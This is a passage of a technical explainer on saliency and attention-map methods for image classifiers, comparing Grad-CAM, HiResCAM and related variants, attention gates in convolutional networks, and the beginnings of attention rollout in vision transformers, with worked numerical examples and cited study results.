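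People also tend to prefer Grad-CAM's heatmaps to HiResCAM's, although Grad-CAM's are less accurate. In a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 42 workers compared the two methods' heatmaps for 250 combinations of picture and class without knowing which method made each one. For most classes, they more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of answers rated Grad-CAM's map as more focused, and 13% chose HiResCAM's.

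The error can also make a network look better than it is. In one photograph, Grad-CAM suggested that the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, but HiResCAM showed that other parts of the picture had contributed. Workers judged HiResCAM's highlight to be bigger than Grad-CAM's in 68% of answers about potted plants.

In medicine, such an error could lead someone to reject a sound model. Draelos and Carin also examined a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, which suggested that the network had used the wrong organ. The researchers selected these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

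### A network with no access to part of the picture

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) devised a test in which they cut the connections from part of the picture to the class score. A correct explanation can't highlight that part, whatever the network has learned, so the test needs neither human judgement nor HiResCAM's proof.

One theorem concerns a small network with one convolutional layer, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small block) and one linear layer. The weights are random, as they are before training, except that the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid are zero, so that half can't affect the output. If the network has more than 20 channels, the average Grad-CAM value is positive at every location where the picture isn't black, including in the disconnected half. The theorem also gives a minimum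 for this average. The minimum rises with the brightness of the image patch at that location and doesn't depend on whether the network used the patch.

The average is positive because ReLU sets negative values to zero. With random weights, a location's value before ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive. The theorem therefore shows only that Grad-CAM's formula doesn't force the disconnected half of the map to zero, not that Grad-CAM favours that half. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained one.

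Their network was a version of VGG-16 with a final grid of 14×14 cells. They permanently set to zero all weights from the bottom nine rows of the grid to the first fully connected layer, so the bottom 54 of the picture's 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of its area, could not affect the score. The researchers call this area the dead zone. After training on ImageNet, the network's top prediction was right for 66.5% of validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same design with nothing disconnected. It was still a reasonable classifier, probably because the main object in ImageNet pictures is usually near the centre.

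The researchers then made two sets of 100 pictures. Each picture had one animal above the dead zone and another of the same kind inside it. They made one set by joining the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the lower part of another, and the other set by using an image generator to depict one animal on top of another. For each heatmap, they divided the norm inside the dead zone by the norm over the whole picture, where the norm is the square root of the summed squared values. The correct result is 0%, and a uniformly bright map would get 49%, the square root of 0.24.

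| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Grad-CAM did better than a uniform map, but it placed a substantial part of its highlight on an animal that couldn't have influenced the network. Its results varied widely between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points on the joined photographs. Every method with a non-zero result applies one weight per channel to the whole grid, except Eigen-CAM, which combines the channels without considering the class.

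HiResCAM gets a perfect 0% because cutting the connections makes all gradients in the bottom nine rows zero. This doesn't show that it is faithful to this network in general, since the network has three fully connected layers and the proof doesn't apply. The experiment shows that Grad-CAM's error survives training in a realistic classifier, but not how large the error is in ordinary networks, which aren't completely cut off from a quarter of the picture.

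### Why a cell need not match the pixels beneath it

HiResCAM makes the opposite error in the same experiment. It leaves the bottom 61% of the picture dark, although only 24% of the picture is unable to affect the class score. The other 37% in the dark area can affect the score, but HiResCAM can never highlight it.

This happens because the layers of this network give each cell of the final grid a receptive field 196 pixels wide. The lowest row of cells still connected is centred 72 pixels from the top of the picture, so its receptive fields extend another 98 pixels down, to the edge of the dead zone at pixel 170. Software that enlarges the map places the values of these cells around pixel 72 and fades them to zero by pixel 88, the centre of the next row. An animal's legs at pixel 150 could therefore raise the score, but the heatmap would show their effect higher up, perhaps on the animal's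 head or on the background.

HiResCAM's proof covers cells but not the final step from cells to pixels. All the methods in this family take that step by stretching the grid over the picture, which assumes that information stays in place as it passes through the network, but convolution doesn't guarantee this. A 3×3 filter with a 1 in the middle of its left column and 0 everywhere else copies every activation one cell to the right. On a 7×7 grid over a 224-pixel picture, that is a shift of 32 pixels, so three such filters would move evidence from a boat near the left edge to a cell close to the middle. HiResCAM would correctly identify the cell that raised the score, but the overlay would highlight the wrong part of the picture.

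Training has no obvious tendency to make networks shift everything sideways like this, so the overlay is usually still a reasonable guide to the general area. It is less reliable for small objects, exact boundaries, and dark areas next to bright ones. Covering the pixels in question and rerunning the network tests more directly whether they mattered.

### Variants that keep one weight per channel

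Eshghi and colleagues cover 57 papers on class activation mapping and methods derived from it. Several of the best-known variants change how Grad-CAM calculates the channel weights but still apply each weight at every location in its channel, so they can't correct the averaging error. In the worked example with the fully connected layer, three of them calculate different weights from Grad-CAM's but produce an identical final map.

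| Method | Weight for A1 | Weight for A2 | Finished map | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2 | −1 | [[1, 0], [0, 0.5]] | One forward and one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.44 | 0 | [[1, 0], [0, 0.5]] | One forward and one backward pass |
| XGrad-CAM | 1.33 | −1.5 | [[1, 0], [0, 0.5]] | One forward and one backward pass |
| Ablation-CAM | 4 | −3 | [[1, 0], [0, 0.5]] | One forward pass, plus one per channel |
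| LayerCAM | Varies by cell | Varies by cell | [[0, 0], [0, 1]] | One forward and one backward pass |
| HiResCAM | Varies by cell | Varies by cell | [[0, 0], [0, 1]] | One forward and one backward pass |

When a picture contains several objects of the same class, Grad-CAM may highlight only one. To address this, Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients and multiplies each positive one by a factor before adding them up. The factor is 1/(2 + T×g), where g is the gradient in a cell and T is the sum of the channel's activations.

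The factor usually makes little difference. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, calculated it for VGG-16 on 10,000 images and found that it was nearly always close to 1/2. In one typical image, most values lay between 0.48 and 0.53. (The worked example has larger gradients, so its factors are much smaller.) Normalising the map removes a constant factor, which leaves Grad-CAM without its negative gradients. Occasionally T×g comes close to −2 and the factor's magnitude becomes very large. The most extreme value was about −1.4 million, and Lerma and Lucas see no justification for giving any cell such importance. They also reject the formula's derivation, which starts from an equation with infinitely many solutions and treats the factors as constants even though they depend on the activations.

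Ignoring negative gradients can improve coverage of the object, but it hides where a channel lowers the class score. Lerma and Lucas found that some software labeled "Grad-CAM" ignores negative gradients, so a published heatmap with that label may not come from the original calculation.

*Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) introduced XGrad-CAM to give the weights a theoretical basis. Its weights meet two requirements as closely as possible. The map should add up to the class score, and each channel's share should equal the drop in the score when that channel is removed. XGrad-CAM averages each channel's gradients, weighted by its activations, so cells where the channel is inactive don't count. For A1, this gives (4×0 + 2×4)/6 = 1.33. The map before ReLU is [[5.33, −4.5], [−1.5, 2.67]], which does add up to 2. Each channel's total is right, but the map still assigns it to the wrong cells.

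### Variants that address saturation

*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) calculates each channel's weight without gradients, by setting one channel at a time to zero and measuring the change in the class score. In the worked example, removing A1 lowers the score from 2 to −6. Dividing this drop of 8 by the original score gives A1 a weight of 4. The weight captures the effect of removing the channel completely, which a gradient may not. The method is much slower than Grad-CAM because it needs a separate run for each of hundreds or thousands of channels, although each run can start from the stored feature maps instead of the picture.

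Ablation-CAM doesn't solve every case of saturation. In the example with activations a and b, removing either channel leaves the score at 1 because the other is enough, so Ablation-CAM would give both channels a weight of zero and produce the same blank map as the gradient methods.

Score-CAM measures the class score that each channel's region produces alone. It enlarges the channel to the size of the picture and uses it as a mask, keeping only the places where the channel is active. If the masks separated a and b cleanly, each would score 1 alone, so both would receive credit. *Score-CAM* also describes a photograph in which Grad-CAM gave the channel covering an animal's head the highest weight of three, although that region raised the score least when shown alone.

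Apart from its slowness, Score-CAM has two weaknesses. Like occlusion maps, it relies on pictures unlike those the network was trained on. It also passes the scores through a softmax, which makes every weight positive, so a channel that counts against the class still adds brightness. In the worked example, A2 would brighten the upper right cell even though that cell lowers the score by 6. Score-CAM does well on tests that show a network only the highlighted region, but those tests closely resemble the way it computes its weights.

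*Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) still uses gradients, but computes them at many points. It blends from a baseline, such as a black image, to the original image in steps, and averages the Grad-CAM maps from those steps. If a and b rise together from 0 to 1, their gradients are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Each gradient averages 0.5, so the two shares add up to the score of 1. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, and the result depends on the baseline.

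This version still averages each channel's gradients over all positions, so it reduces saturation but not the averaging error. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* applies the same idea to each cell of the feature maps separately, which deals with both problems. ShapleyCAM, a more recent method that Eshghi and colleagues review, uses second derivatives as well as gradients to estimate how much each channel contributes. This can help where the score curves, but in the example with a and b the score is flat around the final values, so the second derivatives are zero too.

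### Eigen-CAM and the missing class

*Eigen-CAM* (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) uses no gradients, masks or class scores. It finds the first principal component, which is the combination of channels that accounts for the largest part of the activity in the grid, and displays how strongly each cell matches that combination. This takes one forward pass and a standard matrix calculation. Muhammad and Yeasin wanted a map that still locates objects when the final layers misclassify a picture.

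Eigen-CAM's map is class-agnostic and can be completely wrong as an explanation. In the toy network that recognised a boat by the water, the cloud channel has the most activity. Eigen-CAM gives the two upper cells 7.7 and 8.8 and the two lower cells 0, so the map would highlight the sky and leave the water dark, even though the water supplies most of the boat score. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) also notes that Eigen-CAM doesn't reflect contributions to the class prediction.

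Muhammad and Yeasin treat this independence as a strength. VGG-16 classified one of their pictures as "dogsled" with a probability of 0.543 and gave "collie" only 0.133. Eigen-CAM highlighted the collie, which they count as a success. The map may have succeeded in finding the dog, but it didn't explain why the network classified the picture as "dogsled". They also altered pictures imperceptibly so that the network classified them differently. Eigen-CAM's map stayed almost the same, so it can't explain why the classification changed.

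Even Eigen-CAM's advantage in locating objects is uncertain. Muhammad and Yeasin report an error of 47.67% for Eigen-CAM with VGG-16, against 56.51% for Grad-CAM. But Grad-CAM's figure counts every misclassified image as an error, while Eigen-CAM's depends only on whether the box is right. Eigen-CAM's box was right for about 52% of all images, and Grad-CAM's for about 62% of the images the network classified correctly. Because these are different sets of images, the figures can't establish which method locates objects better.

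### Variants that weight each cell or combine maps

LayerCAM, like HiResCAM, multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell, but it sets negative gradients to zero first. It would therefore also leave the dead zone dark. It is meant to make the finer grids of earlier layers usable. *On Thin Ice* used both methods for aerial photographs because the animals in them were small and often partly hidden. Because LayerCAM removes opposing evidence before adding up the channels, it overstates the support in cells where channels conflict.

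The cell-by-cell approach doesn't require gradients. ReciproCAM, which Eshghi and colleagues class as gradient-free, changes the feature maps at particular locations instead of masking the image with whole channels. It is much faster than Score-CAM because ResNet-50's final grid has only 49 cells but 2,048 channels.

Some 2026 methods combine existing maps. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) introduces RefineCAM to address the coarseness of the final layer's grid. An earlier layer may have 56×56 cells, but its maps are noisy and less specific to the class. RefineCAM multiplies maps from different layers, so the deeper map suppresses noise and the earlier one supplies detail. However, any region that the deeper map wrongly leaves dark stays dark in the combined map.

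Fusion-CAM, by Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), combines Grad-CAM with Score-CAM. It removes the weakest values from the Grad-CAM map, then adds the two maps, weighting each by the class score that its highlighted region gets alone. It then compares this combined map with the Score-CAM map at every pixel. The closer the two values are, the further the result moves from their average toward the larger one. Dekdegue and colleagues assume that agreement indicates evidence the network used. But Grad-CAM and Score-CAM can make the same mistake, and combining them then reinforces it. Both apply one weight per channel to the whole grid, and both highlighted the animal in the dead zone.

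## Attention weights inside convolutional networks

Some convolutional networks contain attention modules, which multiply the feature maps by attention weights. Displaying them requires no gradients or choice of class. How much the weights reveal about the class score depends on what the module multiplies and what the network does afterwards.

### Weighting whole channels

The squeeze-and-excitation block, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, gives each channel one weight. It applies global average pooling to get a list of channel means, z, and passes the list through two small fully connected layers:

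s = sigmoid(W₂ × ReLU(W₁ × z))

W₁ and W₂ are learned weights, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The block then multiplies every cell of channel k by sₖ, called a gate. In the toy boat network, a gate of 1 would leave the water channel unchanged, and a gate of 0.1 would almost remove the cloud channel.

These gates can't produce a location map, because each one has the same value at every position. *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) shows this in its formula. One can display the gates as a bar chart, or multiply the channels by them and add up the results, but the spatial pattern in that sum comes from the feature maps, not from the gates.

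Hu and colleagues examined the gates in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They took 50 images from each of four classes (goldfish, pug, plane and cliff) and averaged the gates of 50 channels at several depths. The averages were nearly the same for all four classes in early layers and differed more in later layers, although each image has only one set of gates.

The pattern changed again in the second-to-last block, where most gates were close to 1, and a gate of exactly 1 does nothing. The last block's gates followed a similar pattern for every class, apart from a change in scale that the classifier could compensate for. Hu and colleagues also found that leaving out the blocks in the network's last stage barely reduced accuracy. A network can therefore compute attention weights that make little difference to its output. These results concern averages and overall accuracy, so they don't show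 how much the gates mattered for a particular picture.

### Weighting locations

The convolutional block attention module, or CBAM, adds a gate for each location. Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, first apply a channel gate much like the one above, except that it uses each channel's maximum as well as its mean. The spatial gate then takes the mean and the maximum across all channels in each cell. This gives two grids, which a 7×7 filter f combines into one:

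M(i, j) = sigmoid(f(mean across channels, maximum across channels))

The module multiplies every channel in cell (i, j) by M(i, j). M is a grid that one can enlarge and lay over the picture. A network with a module in every block has one such map per block.

The spatial gate accounted for little of CBAM's improvement in accuracy. On ImageNet, the top prediction was wrong for 24.56% of images with a plain ResNet-50, 22.80% with the channel gate alone and 22.66% with both gates. Adding the spatial gate therefore made a difference of about 70 of the 50,000 validation images. A network can reach almost the same accuracy without computing the map that CBAM makes available for display. Woo and colleagues trained each version separately, so the figures don't measure what the finished network would lose if someone switched off its spatial gate.

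Medical networks often use a related design called an attention gate. In *Attention U-Net*, Oktay, Schlemper and colleagues (2018) added such gates to a network that outlines organs in CT scans. This type of network first shrinks the grid and then enlarges it again, while skip connections carry fine detail directly from the first half to the second. A gate on a skip connection computes one weight per location:

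αᵢ = sigmoid(ψ · ReLU(Wₓxᵢ + W_g gᵢ + b) + c)

Here xᵢ is the list of features at location i, gᵢ holds features from a coarser layer that covers more of the surroundings, and the other symbols are learned numbers. The gate passes on αᵢxᵢ. The weights were about equal everywhere at the start of training and gradually concentrated on the pancreas, kidneys and spleen. Where this map is dark, little detail passed through the skip connection. The network may still have used that area, because the coarser features reach the output by another route.

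In *Attention Gated Networks*, Schlemper, Oktay and colleagues (2018) adapted the gates to classification. Their network identifies 13 standard views in fetal ultrasound scans. It takes a weighted average of the features at two layers and a plain average at a third, and a fully connected layer combines all three. The gates helped the smallest network most, raising its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.899 to 0.922. The largest network's score rose only from 0.931 to 0.933.

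Schlemper and colleagues warn that the attention map outlines the region that distinguishes the classes, which may not be the whole object. As a sonographer moves the probe towards a standard view, parts of the anatomy already appear in frames that count as background. These parts don't help identify the view, so the map may leave them out.

### Weights that add up to one

Other designs use the softmax function, which makes the locations compete for a fixed total. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, used it in a network that writes captions. Before each word, the network computes a score eᵢ for every location from the image features there and from its hidden state, which summarises the words so far. It then turns the scores into weights and mixes the features accordingly:

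αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ), z = Σᵢ αᵢaᵢ

In these formulas, aᵢ is the list of features at location i. A second version of the network picks a single location at random, using the weights as probabilities. The weights change from word to word, so each word gets its own map. Xu and colleagues show captions in which the weights for a word lie on the object it names. They also use maps for incorrect captions to suggest what led to the mistake.

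Although each word has its own map, the map doesn't explain why the network chose that word over another. The network computes the weights before it chooses the word, so if "dog" and "cat" were both candidates for the next position, they would have the same map. The choice also depends directly on the previous word and the hidden state. The network multiplies the whole mixture z by another gate, β, which lies between 0 and 1. If β is 0.05, the image features have little influence on the next word, but the map looks the same as when β is 1.

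Training also affects where the weights fall. Xu and colleagues added a penalty that pushes each location's total weight over the whole caption towards 1. This improved the captions, but it means a location may receive weight partly because it received little for earlier words.

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, applied softmax weights to patches of an image. Their method suits pathology, where a tissue image may have a label such as "malignant" but no marks showing where the cancer is. The network turns each patch into a list of features hₖ and computes

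aₖ = exp(w · tanh(V hₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(w · tanh(V hⱼ)), z = Σₖ aₖhₖ

where w and V are learned. A final layer classifies the whole image from z. The researchers tested this on 100 images of colon tissue, which they cut into 27×27-pixel patches around cell nuclei. The task was to tell whether an image contained any epithelial cells, the type from which colon cancer originates. Attention pooling classified 90.4% of images correctly, compared with 86.0% when the network simply averaged the patches. In the example they show, the highlighted patches largely matched those with epithelial cells.

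Ilse and colleagues describe the weights as a "proxy" for patch scores. They apply min–max normalisation to the weights in their heatmaps, so patches with nearly equal weights can look very different.

### Reading sigmoid and softmax weights

A sigmoid gate's value can be interpreted without looking at other locations. A value of 0.9 scales the features at its location to 90%, and every location in the image can have that value at once. A softmax weight is a share of a fixed total, so it depends on how many locations there are and how high the others score. Images in one dataset that Ilse and colleagues used have up to 672 patches. A weight of 0.01 is almost seven times the average for 672 patches, but a tenth of the average for ten.

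Schlemper and colleagues found softmax weights too sparse for ultrasound images and too sensitive to local changes in brightness. For classification, they instead subtracted the lowest score from every score and divided each result by the sum of the results. The table shows the weights each method gives the same three locations, first with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and then with 3 added to every score.

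| Method | Scores 2, 1, 0 | Scores 5, 4, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 |
| Softmax | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Subtract lowest, divide by total | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |

When all the scores are high, the sigmoid gates are nearly all open and the module has little effect. Softmax weights do not show this, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Min–max normalisation would hide it in a sigmoid map too, by stretching values between 0.95 and 0.99 to the full range from dark to bright. A sigmoid map should therefore use a fixed colour scale from 0 to 1, and a softmax map should either be labelled with the number of locations or show each weight relative to the average.

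### Self-attention beside convolutions

Self-attention computes a separate set of weights for every location. As Hafiz, Parah and Bhat (2021) explain in *Attention mechanisms and deep learning for machine vision*, each location has three learned lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares a location's query with the keys of all locations, turns the results into weights with softmax, and mixes the values accordingly:

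output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all locations, and d is the length of a query.

Convolutional networks can combine self-attention with ordinary filters. *Attention Augmented Convolutional Networks* (2019) uses self-attention to produce additional feature maps instead of rescaling existing ones. *On the Integration of Self-Attention and Convolution* (2021) describes BoTNet, which replaces some of the last convolutions with self-attention.

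*On estimating gaze by self-attention augmented convolutions* (2020) uses layers that run self-attention and an ordinary convolution in parallel. Each attention head (one of several parallel copies of the self-attention operation) has a map for every location, so there is no single attention map to display. With eight heads and a 14×14 grid, one layer has 1,568 maps. Vision transformers, which rely on self-attention throughout, have the same problem. The augmented layers place the convolution's channels next to those from self-attention, so a location with little attention weight can still affect the output through the convolution.

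### Why a weight is not a contribution

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights can explain predictions, including in pathology, but simple arithmetic shows that a weight alone is not enough. Suppose a network pools patches as Ilse and colleagues do and then applies one linear layer. With class weights v and bias b, the class score is

S = b + v · z = b + Σₖ aₖ × (v · hₖ)

The term v · hₖ, which can be positive or negative, is the evidence in patch k for the class. The patch contributes this evidence multiplied by its attention weight. The table shows three patches and two classes, with a bias of zero.

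| | Attention weight | Evidence for class A | Contribution to A | Evidence for class B | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Patch 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch 3 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.57 | | 1.4 |

The attention map is brightest on patch 1, which contributes almost nothing to class A. Patch 2 receives less than a third of the attention but supplies nearly all of A's score. Patch 3 counts against A, but the map can't show this because attention weights are never negative. For class B, the same map happens to highlight the correct patch. The evidence values, which are easy to compute, distinguish the two cases, but the map does not.

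A patch's contribution also differs from the effect of removing it, because the remaining softmax weights must again add up to one. Without patch 1, the weights of patches 2 and 3 become 0.67 and 0.33, and the score for class A rises from 0.57 to 1.67. Patch 1 made a small positive contribution, but its large weight left less weight for the strong evidence in patch 2. With softmax pooling, removing a patch lowers the score only if its evidence is greater than the weighted average of all patches. Sigmoid gates don't redistribute weight in this way if each gate depends only on its own location.

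*A deep multiple instance learning approach based on coarse labels* (2025), which deals with land-cover maps, uses a separate attention layer for each class. This makes the attention maps class-specific, but each weight still needs to be multiplied by the evidence, which may be weak or negative.

### What later layers and skip connections change

The breakdown into contributions is exact only if everything after the pooling is linear. *On the detection of Out-Of-Distribution samples in Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) describes a typical network of this kind, in which a convolutional network processes the patches, followed by attention pooling and one linear layer. If the convolutional network processes each patch separately, the evidence in a patch depends only on that patch's pixels. This avoids the overlapping receptive fields that make it hard to match the cells of a feature map to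 pixels.

This calculation no longer works if a nonlinear layer follows pooling. Suppose the network subtracts 0.5 from class A's total of 0.57 and applies ReLU, which gives a final score of 0.07. Subtracting either patch 1's contribution of 0.07 or patch 2's contribution of 0.6 from the total would reduce the final score to zero, even though patch 2's contribution is much larger.

Attention modules in the middle of a network are even harder to interpret. Later convolutions mix neighbouring cells and combine channels with positive and negative weights, so a location that one module amplifies may support the class, oppose it or have no effect. Later layers can also cancel a gate's effect. If a gate halves a channel and the next layer doubles it, the output is the same as with no gate.

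In a ResNet with squeeze-and-excitation or CBAM, the gate also acts on only part of the signal. Each block adds the result of its convolutions, F(x), to its unchanged input, x. The module scales only the first part:

y = x + gate × F(x)

If x is 5 and F(x) is 2 in some cell, a gate of 0 gives an output of 5 and a gate of 1 gives 7. The attention map would show these two gates as its darkest and brightest possible values, although the first output is still five sevenths of the second.

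### Grad-CAM before and after a gate

Grad-CAM can include the effect of a gate, but this depends on where one takes the map. Consider a network whose last steps are a spatial gate M, global average pooling and a linear classifier. Let Fₖ be the channels before the gate, wₖ the classifier's weights for the class, and Z the number of cells. Leaving out the bias, the class score is

S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j) × [ Σₖ wₖFₖ(i, j) ]

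After the gate, the activations are M(i, j) × Fₖ(i, j), and the gradient is wₖ/Z in every cell. Averaging therefore changes nothing, and the Grad-CAM map before ReLU is

(1/Z) × M(i, j) × Σₖ wₖFₖ(i, j)

This is exactly what each cell adds to the score, including the effect of the gate.

Before the gate, the activations are Fₖ(i, j). If one holds the gate fixed, the gradient is wₖM(i, j)/Z, which varies from cell to cell. Grad-CAM averages it over all cells, so only the gate's mean, M̄, remains:

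(1/Z) × M̄ × Σₖ wₖFₖ(i, j)

The spatial pattern of the gate has disappeared, and normalisation then removes M̄ as well, so the heatmap looks as though there were no gate. This is the averaging error that Draelos and Carin identified, but here an attention module causes it instead of a fully connected layer. The table shows an example with one channel, four cells and a class weight of 4.

| | Feature before gate | Gate | Grad-CAM after gate | Grad-CAM before gate |
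|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left cell | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Upper right cell | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Lower left cell | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower right cell | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 5.4 | 7 |

The class score is 5.4, and the upper right cell contributes two thirds of it. But the Grad-CAM map taken before the gate peaks in the upper left cell, even though the gate blocks most of that cell's activation. HiResCAM gives the correct map both before and after the gate because it doesn't average the gradients. A channel gate doesn't cause this problem because it has the same value in every cell, so averaging doesn't change it.

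In practice, the network computes the gate from the same features, so changing a feature changes both the gate and the value that passes through it. Oktay and colleagues write out a term for each effect in their training formula, and ordinary backpropagation includes both. A Grad-CAM map taken before the gate will therefore usually differ somewhat from the simple formula above. In CBAM, for example, the 7×7 filter lets one cell's features change the gates up to three cells away. A map taken after the gate has no extra term for changes in the gate.

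Skip connections add another point at which the map can be taken. If the last block adds its ungated input after the gate, a map taken right after the gate leaves out that input's contribution. The safest choice in a ResNet is the last block's output, after the addition and the ReLU, because the map then accounts for the whole score apart from the bias. Anyone who publishes a Grad-CAM heatmap for a network with attention modules should therefore report whether it was taken before the gate, after the gate or after the addition.

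Woo and colleagues used Grad-CAM to compare a plain ResNet-50, one with squeeze-and-excitation and one with CBAM. In their example pictures, the heatmaps for the CBAM network covered the object more completely, and the network gave the correct class a higher probability. They suggest that CBAM helps the network use features of the object. But they give only example pictures and don't measure how much the heatmaps overlap the object. They also specify the layer only as the "last convolutional outputs", which could mean any of the three points. The comparison doesn't show CBAM's attention weights, so it isn't evidence of whether those weights are a good explanation.

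### Training attention to match annotated regions

Researchers can also train a network so that its map falls on regions people have marked. Hafiz and colleagues describe an earlier example, a network that detects the eye disease glaucoma. Part of the network predicts an attention map, and training penalises differences between this map and a reference map.

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, use the same idea with a different kind of map. What they call attention is a Grad-CAM heatmap for the correct class, so their method doesn't need an attention module. Each training image comes with a mask that outlines the object. The method computes the heatmap's average brightness inside the mask, α, and outside it, β, and adds the difference to the usual classification loss:

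loss = classification loss + λ × (β − α)

The factor λ, set to 1, controls the strength of the added term. Some earlier methods penalise only brightness outside the object, so a heatmap with one bright cell inside a 20-cell mask does as well as one that covers the whole mask. The new loss adds −0.05 for the first heatmap and −1 for the second, so training favours full coverage.

Hundal and colleagues tested six networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, on breast ultrasound images and photographs of pets and flowers. After their training, the heatmaps on new images overlapped with the objects far more than after ordinary training. For a ResNet-18 on the pet photographs, the intersection over union rose from 10.8% to 67.2%. The training therefore achieved its direct aim, but the networks may still have used the background. The receptive field of a cell over the object extends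 beyond the object, so a network could reduce the loss by moving information about the background into cells inside the mask.

The researchers therefore also ran removal and insertion tests. For removal, they blacked out pixels in the order the heatmap ranked them. For insertion, they started with a black image and restored pixels in the same order. In both tests they tracked the network's probability for the class, which should fall quickly during removal and rise quickly during insertion if the heatmap is faithful. They summarised each test by the area under the probability curve.

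| CAMAL compared with | Area under removal curve (lower is better) | Area under insertion curve (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.6% lower | 6.4% higher |
| Training guided by CLIP | 39% lower | 35.3% higher |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement in faithfulness of over 35%, but this is relative to a version in which CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, supplied the reference regions in place of the masks. Hundal and colleagues inspected these regions and found that some were incomplete or lay on the background. The larger improvement therefore mostly shows that accurate masks are better than poor substitutes. The comparison with ordinary training is a better test of whether supervision helps at all, and it showed only a modest improvement.

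Even that improvement has more than one explanation. A CAMAL heatmap covers most of the object, so the removal test blacks out the object first, which would probably lower the confidence of almost any classifier. The two networks were also trained differently and may react differently to blacked-out pixels. Blacking out the same pixels for both networks would help distinguish a change in what the network uses from a change in what its heatmap covers.

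The method gave higher classification accuracy than ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, though some of the gains were not statistically significant. The ResNet-18 improved from 73.9% to 78.2% on the pet photographs, while a vision transformer fell from 86.6% to 84.0%. The method needs masks for the training images, and it increased training time by between 0.2% and 73%.

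This kind of supervision assumes that the network should rely on the whole object and nothing else. That makes sense for a network that recognises boats by the water around them, but in other tasks the surroundings may be legitimate evidence. Training this way also changes the network, so it can't be used to test whether an existing network relies on the background.

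## Attention maps and Grad-CAM in vision transformers

Attention modules are optional in a convolutional network, but a vision transformer depends on attention throughout, because self-attention is the only step in which information passes between different parts of the picture. This makes its attention weights a natural candidate for an explanation, but the network computes millions of them for each picture, and combining them into one heatmap requires assumptions that are often wrong. Grad-CAM needs a grid of feature maps, and it isn't obvious what to use as one in a standard vision transformer.

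### Patches, heads and the class token

ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, cuts a 224×224-pixel picture into a 14×14 grid of patches, each 16×16 pixels. A learned linear layer turns each of the 196 patches into a token, a list of 768 numbers, and the network adds information about the patch's position. It also adds a class token, which starts the same for every picture and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers. The classifier uses only this token. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) describes it as a summary of the whole sequence.

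Each layer applies self-attention to these tokens, as some convolutional networks do to locations. One token's query and another's key determine how much the first takes from the second, and the second token's value is what it takes. A query of [2, 1] and a key of [1, 3] give a score of 2×1 + 1×3 = 5. Scaling the scores and applying softmax turns them into a matrix of attention weights, W:

W = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = W V

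Each row of W shows how much one token takes from each of the 197 tokens.

ViT-B/16 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Each head has its own learned matrices, so different heads can link different patches. Another learned matrix mixes the heads' outputs, and a skip connection adds the result to the token's previous content. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately and adds its result to that token. For one picture, the heads compute about 5.6 million attention weights in total.

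### The last layer's class-token row

The simplest attention map shows the class token's attention weight on each patch in the last layer. One averages the class token's row of W over the heads, drops the token's weight on itself, arranges the other 196 weights in the 14×14 grid and enlarges the result. The map is class-agnostic, like any plain display of attention weights.

This row is a good choice because the classifier ignores the other tokens, so no other attention weights in the last layer can affect the classification. But by then a patch's token no longer describes only that patch. It has passed through 11 layers of self-attention, each of which could have added information from anywhere in the picture. A bright cell over a boat shows that the class token drew on the token at that position, which may also carry information about the water.

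### Attention rollout

Attention rollout is an attempt to trace this mixing back to the original patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average each layer's attention matrix over the heads and combine it with an identity matrix, I, which represents the skip connection. They then multiply the matrices from the first layer to the last:

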